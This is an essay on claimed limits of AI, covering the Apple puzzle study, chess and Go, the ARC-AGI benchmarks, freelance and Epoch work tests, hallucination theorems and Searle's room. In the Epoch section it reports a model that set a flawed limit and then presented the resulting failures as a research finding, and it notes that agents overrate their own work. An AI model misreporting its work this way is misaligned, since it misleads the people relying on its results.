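The strawberry question is probably a case of contamination. By November 2025 the leading models answered it correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows them failing on misspelled and made-up words, and presents evidence that developers had trained them on the question. The examples come from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

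### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple argued that long chains of thought have a hard limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates how fast the solutions to the puzzles grow.

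| Puzzle | Moves needed | Moves for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking N blocks | roughly N | roughly 10 |
| Jumping checkers, N of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 120 |
| Tower of Hanoi with N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | 1,023 |

Ordinary language models did better on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better on those of medium difficulty. Both failed completely on the hardest puzzles, no matter how much computing power they could use. The reasoning models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard for them.

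A reply soon afterwards objected that the models had reached their output limit. The test required them to list every move, and a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, the answer would need about 330,000 tokens, more than these models could write. Another objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this, so it was a mistake to mark models wrong for failing to solve them.

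Limits on answer length were not the main reason models failed the Tower of Hanoi test. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks, a size at which the models Apple tested had failed almost completely. Eight disks take only 255 moves, and the 30,000-token limit cut no answer short.

Even with the impossible puzzles removed, the Apple paper shows that the models of early 2025 were bad at puzzles that need long sequences of moves without a mistake. It is much weaker evidence of a ceiling for reasoning models in general. About a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the new planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it, which are different from the Apple puzzles but also need long sequences of correct moves.

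### The main means in each case

The other claimed limits had a wider range of causes than arithmetic did.

| Case | Main means | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| XOR in networks with hidden layers | A way to train hidden layers (backpropagation) | Very |
| Past tense of English verbs | A network that keeps sounds in order, with more layers | Fairly |
| Translation | Networks that read whole sentences, then training on far more ordinary text | Fairly, but not how much each contributed |
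| Recognising objects | More labelled photographs and faster processors | Fairly |
| Winograd schemas | Pretraining on more text, and fine-tuning on similar problems | Very |
| GPT-3's mistakes about everyday situations | Fine-tuning on human examples and ratings, then stronger models | Not very |
| Planning in Blocksworld | Long chains of thought and reinforcement learning | Fairly |
| MATH up to 2022 | Training on mathematical text, written steps and many attempts per problem | Very |
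| Olympiad gold | Reinforcement learning and long attempts at each proof | Fairly |
| Open problems in mathematics | Stronger reasoning models, sometimes with a mathematician's guidance | Not very |
| Bar and medical exams | Stronger general models | Fairly |
| Turing test | Stronger general models and a persona prompt | Very, for the persona |
| Long multiplication | Written steps and reinforcement learning | Fairly |

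The attributions are least certain for the most recent results, because companies no longer publish how they train their best models. The olympiad entry, for example, relies partly on DeepSeek's account of its own model. "Stronger general models" is also a vague cause. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, but OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

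Naming a main cause can also mislead when two causes only work together. On the MATH benchmark, written steps helped only once models were large, so the improvement depended on both.

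## Is the definition of intelligence changed after each success?

People are often less impressed by a machine once they know how it works, and may decide that its task never needed intelligence. Researchers call this tendency the *AI effect*. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied "that's not thinking". She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. That can make AI look unsuccessful even if nobody changes their idea of intelligence.

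The best-known version of the AI effect is the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler wrote in his *CV* that he actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. For them, whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else, so no achievement by either could count as evidence of intelligence. The misquotation, by contrast, could just be a joke about which problems the field works on.

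### Chess

In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that one much-praised program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Many people remember him for a broader claim, that computers would never play good chess. After the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, Dreyfus insisted that he had only been reporting the state of the art.

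But Dreyfus had also made claims about the future. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) explains that he sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go among the "complex formal" ones. He expected work on these to succeed only with a different type of computer, one whose individual components would not "carry out simple, easily described functions", a description he borrowed from the mathematician Claude Shannon.

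In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It had special chess chips but was still a conventional digital computer, and it won by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus described the programs of 1965 accurately, but he was wrong that chess needed another kind of machine.

Hofstadter had made a clearer prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted this after 18 years. Hofstadter had already given up the idea in February 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, but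 now realised that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as planes fly without flapping their wings.

### Go

Go is much harder than chess for a program that relies on search. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player has about 250. Looking four moves ahead means checking about 1.5 million sequences (35⁴) in chess and about 3.9 billion (250⁴) in Go. It is also harder to tell who is winning in Go, because a program can't get a rough answer by counting pieces, as it can in chess.

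Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The article added that a victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years.

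DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. The win that was expected to take a hundred years had taken 19. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so its search could ignore most of the roughly 250 possible moves. Dreyfus had said that human masters notice the promising parts of a board before they start calculating, and that programs couldn't, but AlphaGo did something similar. Shannon's description also fits neural networks fairly well, since it is usually hard to say what a single unit contributes, though AlphaGo's networks ran on ordinary digital hardware.

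People disagreed about what the match had shown. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative. Yann LeCun wrote that true AI was still far off because most human and animal learning happens without labels or rewards, and nobody knew how to make machines learn that way. He had said the same before the match. Later evidence gave some support to doubts that such programs understood the game. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a powerful program of similar design. He used a weakness that another program had discovered, slowly encircling KataGo's stones in a way that a human expert would easily notice.

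### Retreat or discovery?

A critic who stops treating chess or Go as a sign of intelligence after a machine succeeds at it may be certain that machines can't think, and willing to give up any test to protect that conclusion. Or the machine's success may have shown that the task never needed the ability it was supposed to measure. These two cases can look the same from outside, since the critic says "that's not thinking" in both.

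What the critic said earlier can help distinguish them. A critic who named in advance what would count, and accepts it when it happens, isn't retreating. If the critic then proposes a new test, it should follow from the original argument. Suppose someone says chess needs intelligence because nobody can search all possible games. If a program wins by searching far more positions than people can, it is reasonable to look next for a task where search doesn't help. Proposing poetry instead would be a retreat, unless the critic can explain what poetry has to do with search.

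Hofstadter does fairly well by this standard. He had stated his view in print, and when it proved wrong he gave up the premise that chess requires thought. The same 1979 book already contained a different test. In a *Bongard problem*, the solver sees six pictures on the left and six on the right and must find the rule that separates them. Hofstadter thought that skill at these problems lay very close to the core of pure intelligence, "if there is such a thing".

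The Go prediction fared worse, because the newspaper had said beforehand what a victory would mean and few people accepted that meaning in 2016. But most of the people who dismissed AlphaGo were not those who had praised Go as a test in 1997. McCorduck's chorus has many members, so it can seem to change its standards even if no member does. A fair comparison uses statements made by the same person or organisation before and after the success.

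### ARC-AGI

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at chess or any other fixed task isn't a measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. To measure it, he designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, which resemble Bongard problems.

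Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, the first grid contains a blue block of four cells and a red block of nine, and the second contains only the red block. The rule could be "keep the red block" or "keep the biggest block". In the next pair, a red block of two cells disappears and a green block of six stays, so only "keep the biggest block" fits both pairs. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and produce the right answer cell by cell. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that each puzzle uses a different rule, though some concepts recur. People find the puzzles easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test set and together solved every puzzle.

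Chollet claimed in 2019 that the puzzles did not seem approachable by any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning. The claim held up well for about five years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it reached 87.5%. At the same price for computing, that would cost about $3,400 a puzzle, whereas Chollet estimated that a person would do one for about $5.

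Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He also predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. That benchmark came out in March 2025, and the released version of o3 scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it.

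ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, replaces the puzzles with small games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and how to win. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median number taken by the people who completed that level.

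At first the models failed almost completely. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often recognized what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test conditions.

### Which of Astra's scores counts?

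The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from memory. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the higher score is the more natural comparison with them.

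OpenAI had an obvious interest in that view. In July it complained, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 could do. Chollet answered before anyone knew Astra's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer could use. By that rule the 99.9% counts. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should also manage with the standard harness. The best score with that harness is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

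| Version | Released | Early score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, with preserved reasoning) |

The latest scores for the first two versions come from ARC Prize's results table. A model first passed 85% on the original puzzles after five years. Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on the second version by June 2026, so passing 85% took at most 15 months. On the third version, it took less than six months.

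### Did Chollet move the goalposts?

Chollet mostly did not change his definition of intelligence after each success. The later versions of the ARC benchmark still measure how well a system copes with something new, which was the point of his 2019 paper, and he announced both his doubts about o3 and his prediction for the second version before anyone could check them. When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It has also admitted that it was wrong to expect AI to need many more actions than people even on games the AI solved, since Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

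Cost was a good objection to o3, since Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency, but it is now much weaker. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an open model running offline on four modest graphics processors reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours. These figures leave out the cost of training the underlying models on enormous amounts of text, and Chollet's definition would count that training as experience.

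Part of the task needs very little experience or general ability. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles, and it solved 44% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The network can't do anything else, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 isn't evidence of general intelligence. Chollet could reply that learning so much from about a thousand puzzles is the efficiency he wanted to measure, but then a system can have a good deal of that efficiency in one small area.

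The next step is harder to justify from the original argument. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can do its tasks, it will be another attempt to find what Chollet described in 2024 as easy for people and hard for AI. If they can't, ARC Prize will have started to measure something else, and failing the test would no longer distinguish a machine from most people.

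### Changing one's mind in public

Some critics have said openly they were wrong. In June 2022, Hofstadter published a list of absurd questions that had fooled GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines as intelligent as people were very far away, and now feared they would soon eclipse humanity. He mentioned chess, Go and translation among the supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached. In July 2023 he still sharply criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

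Steven Pinker made a narrower concession in 2022, admitting that GPT-3 and similar models had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. But he denied that this brought anyone closer to AGI, a concept he considers meaningless, or made GPT-3 a good model of the human mind. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, while children speak well after three years. This standard predates GPT-3, since Pinker's 1988 dispute with Rumelhart and McClelland was also about how people learn language. He also doubted that bigger models would stop making the kinds of blunders Marcus and Davis had collected, but GPT-4 soon showed that he was largely mistaken.

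### Declaring victory too early

The opposite mistake is to treat one success as proof of a general ability. In the 1950s Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon then built the General Problem Solver and presented it as a simulation of human thought. Chauvet recounts that they admitted knowing this only for a "small fragment of behavior", but Simon was already writing that intuition and judgment were beginning to lose their mystery. Dreyfus's 1965 paper was largely a reply to such claims, and he was right that early successes in AI had often led to unexpected difficulties.

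Astra's result in September 2026 also led to exaggeration. Many reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6, which suggested an enormous jump in two months. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times as high, and ARC Prize called it a step change. But the games have fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness, so even a perfect score doesn't show how well Astra would learn in less orderly surroundings.

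## Which claimed limits still hold at the end of 2026?

AI still falls short of people in much paid work, which is less orderly than the games in ARC-AGI-3. A client may ask for an animated advertisement, for example, and decide whether it is acceptable only after seeing it.

A claimed limit still holds at the end of 2026 if people can pass a test of it and the best systems failed that test in the second half of the year. The unsolved Millennium Prize Problems don't qualify, since no person has solved them either.

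### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, to find out how much remote work AI could do by itself. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

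Evaluators score the AI's work from 1 to 3 by comparing it with the professional's. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject the work, a 2 means it is as good as the professional's, and a 3 means it is better. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues preferred this overall judgement to a checklist because a design can satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three people evaluate each result and the majority decides.

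In October 2025, the best agent (a model that can use software to carry out a task) scored 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "most economically valuable remote work currently remains far beyond" the capabilities of AI agents. The July 2026 results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

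| Results from | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, and about two-thirds of the gain came after July. Some of the earlier improvement came from a better setup. In 2025 an agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By July it had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, which helped because the agents tended to overrate their own work. But Fable 5.1, the version just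 before Fable 5.2, scored only 17.9%, so most of the latest gain probably comes from the model itself.

The 2025 claim is now half true. Fable 5.2 still fails on 141 of the 240 projects, so "most" is right, but "far beyond" no longer is. An agent also doesn't need to score 100% to match people, because the index compares it with the one professional who did each job, and a second professional with the same brief would sometimes do worse.

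Early failures were often crude. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. By July the faults were harder to spot. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection its prongs were too crude for professional work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

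An automatic judge can also miss faults like these. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and agents are still weak at using software this way.

Agents' success rate didn't fall as the time a professional needed for a job went up. In July they still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to appear, so an agent could score 100% and still be unable to do many remote jobs.

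### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, wrote an essay for the group about trying to get AI agents to do his job. They failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. A larger test in October covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

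In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score each task by the share of Epoch's requirements for human staff that the model meets. Anything below 100% is a fail, because someone would have to find and fix the faults. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

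In November Epoch tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and kept their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better work by people, the fault that the second agent was meant to correct in the freelance projects.

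A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still rarely pass a task, because small chances of failure add up, as they do over the steps of a long multiplication. If a task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one with probability 0.82 would pass about 2% of the time, and one at 0.97 would pass 54% of the time. Passes could therefore come quickly as models improve, but they could also take longer, because Hong and colleagues think the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

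Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why there are no passes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are removed from a test once AI can do them, the results will continue to show failures until few tasks are left.

### Must language models invent facts?

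In May 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Two theorems imply that language models can't avoid them, given assumptions that a useful model needn't satisfy.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a base model, which has only learned to imitate text. They sort all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text and half are random errors. The model's answer is "valid" if it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If it gets a share q of the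 quiz wrong, then the share of errors among the statements it generates is at least

2q − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates as valid and the total probability that the source of the training text gives to the same statements. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small because it pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the text.

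Take a person whose birthday the training text never mentions. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so it rates every date as an error and gets the valid half of the quiz wrong. With q = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is

2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997.

The model's true error rate, if it picks a date at random, is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

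For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be one that hasn't appeared at all.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model's δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. Such a model imitates ordinary text very badly, but developers don't need a good imitation. After pretraining, they can teach a model to answer when it has the information and decline when it doesn't.

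Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the fact that models still guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. Suppose instead that a wrong answer cost three points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would then be worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

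points, and the model would do better to decline unless it was at least 75% sure.

In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. It also got slightly fewer right, 22% against 24%, so it would have ranked lower on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

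Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved a broader theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by some function that a computer could calculate, and count any other answer as a hallucination. They show that if a program can list all the models in some class, there is one such function that every model in the class gets wrong infinitely often. They construct it by making the correct answer to the first question differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differ from the first two models' answers, and so on. Each model is then wrong on every question from its own place in the list onwards.

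*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from this that hallucination is an innate limitation, that no prompt or training method can remove it, and that models will always need outside help, such as a search tool or a person. But the proof defines the correct answers in terms of the models' answers, whereas a real fact such as a person's birthday doesn't depend on what a model answers. The same argument would show that any encyclopedia program hallucinates. Under this definition, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination wherever the function gives a different answer, so declining to answer doesn't escape the theorem, though it does avoid inventing a fact. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing abilities, and recalling a birthday is surely such a problem.

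Being wrong infinitely often can also be harmless. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would be wrong on infinitely many of them, but hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this objection precise and argues that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

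So neither theorem shows that models must keep inventing facts. But models still do, and newer ones aren't always better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower.

A ranking can hide this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, one model might get 65 right and 25 wrong and decline 10, while another gets 45 right and 10 wrong and declines 45. The first model wins by 40 points to 35, but it answered wrongly on 25 of the 35 questions it didn't get right, compared with 10 of 55 for the second. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's June 2026 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the overall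 index but 15th at avoiding hallucinations.

The best evidence that the problem is fading comes from heavy users such as the business professor Ethan Mollick, who writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one person's experience, mostly with tasks where the model could look things up, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding. Models also give false answers for reasons other than missing facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes questions where a familiar association suggests one answer and a physical or practical detail in the prompt suggests another, as in the question about walking to the car wash.

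### Learning on the job and from little text

A language model normally can't retain a correction for months as a new employee would, because its weights stay fixed after training. It can use the correction later only if somebody stores it as text and puts it back into the prompt. Training the network further can erase skills it learned earlier. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill because both depended on the same weights.

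OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover each game's rules. This is strong evidence that models can now learn something new without any change to their weights. But the learning consists of written reasoning and lasts only as long as the model has access to it. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That improvement came with the release of new models, whereas a person gets better by playing. Neither result tests whether a single model can accumulate skill on a job as a person does, so they don't settle the claim that it can't.

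Pinker's objection that children need far fewer words than GPT-3 did is also hard to test on leading models, because no company would train one on so little text. A child who hears 10 million words a year will have heard 30 million by the age of three. GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion, about 17,000 times as many. In 2023 researchers started BabyLM, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words. That year's best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words on its tests of grammar and language understanding, though they went over the same text many times. So a network can learn a good deal of English from about as many words as a teenager has heard. But this doesn't show that a network can learn to hold a conversation from that many words, as three-year-olds do from fewer, and a result from 2023 can't establish that the limit still holds in 2026.

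### Household robots and fine detail

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. That contrast still largely holds. In 2025 a robot from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, but it often made mistakes at things people find easy.

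General models are improving quickly at controlling robots, at least in simulation. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on the RoboDojo Sim test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists this among the release's main advances. But simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones, such as a wet glass or a crumpled shirt, and the table has no human score. Moravec's claim is clearly weakening, but only a trial in ordinary homes could show how much of it still holds.

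Models that read images have had trouble with details that people see at a glance. In 2024, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models simple questions about shapes, such as whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. On average the models got less than 60% right, though people should get nearly all of them. Two years later, models are much better at the related task of reading charts. On the Chartography test, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% without tools, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1.

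| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot tasks | 27.6% | 39.4% | 29.8% | – | 64.9% |
| Reading charts | 44.8% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 73.4% |

The best models still lose more than a quarter of the marks on charts. Without a human score, this is not yet evidence that people see better, and it's impossible to say how much of the shortfall comes from poor visual perception and how much from the difficulty of the charts. The three best models score within three points of each other, which may mean that some of the questions are very hard or flawed.

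### Claims that no score can settle

Many people who accept all of these results would still deny that a language model understands anything. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Since the person still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of person and rule book might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't.

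No test score can decide between them, because both sides agree about what the answers will be. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis according to the rule

new odds = old odds × P(score | understanding) / P(score | no understanding).

Suppose someone puts the odds that a model understands at 1 to 9, and the model then gets a perfect score. If a model without understanding would be just as likely to get that score, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Further perfect scores won't change the odds either.

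The claim that a network lacks understanding becomes testable if a critic adds a prediction, such as that the network will fail when the wording changes. Marcus and Davis did roughly this with GPT-3. If the network passes, though, a critic who follows Searle can give up the prediction and still hold that the network doesn't understand. Evidence about how a network produces its answers might help more, as Ned Block's objection to the Turing test implies, but people would first have to agree on which internal processes count as understanding.

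"Artificial general intelligence" has a milder version of this problem, because predictions follow from many of its definitions. Mollick defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. Results from the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests are currently evidence against AI having met that definition. They would have little bearing on whether an AI met a definition that required consciousness.

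## How often are claims of impossibility refuted, and how should a new one be weighed?

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong". The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes it in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI (Brooks, 2017). The history of AI seems to support Clarke, since machines have now done most of the famous things that critics thought impossible for them.

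We can't use famous examples to estimate how often claims of impossibility fail, because people retell the claims that went badly wrong. Plenty of people must have said in 1970 that no computer would hold a decent conversation by 1980, and they were right, but nobody retells their predictions. Nobody can score a vague claim such as "machines will never really understand", so it counts neither for nor against the critics.

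### Why the lags seem to shrink

The table lists 16 claims that machines have since met or refuted. Some of the dates depend on how one reads the claim.

| Claim | Made | Met | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: no machine will pass his test for at least 100 years | 1952 | 2025 | 73 |
| Bar-Hillel: unaided translation won't match a qualified translator | 1960 | 2024 | 64 |
| Minsky and Papert: more trained layers will bring little | 1969 | 1986 | 17 |
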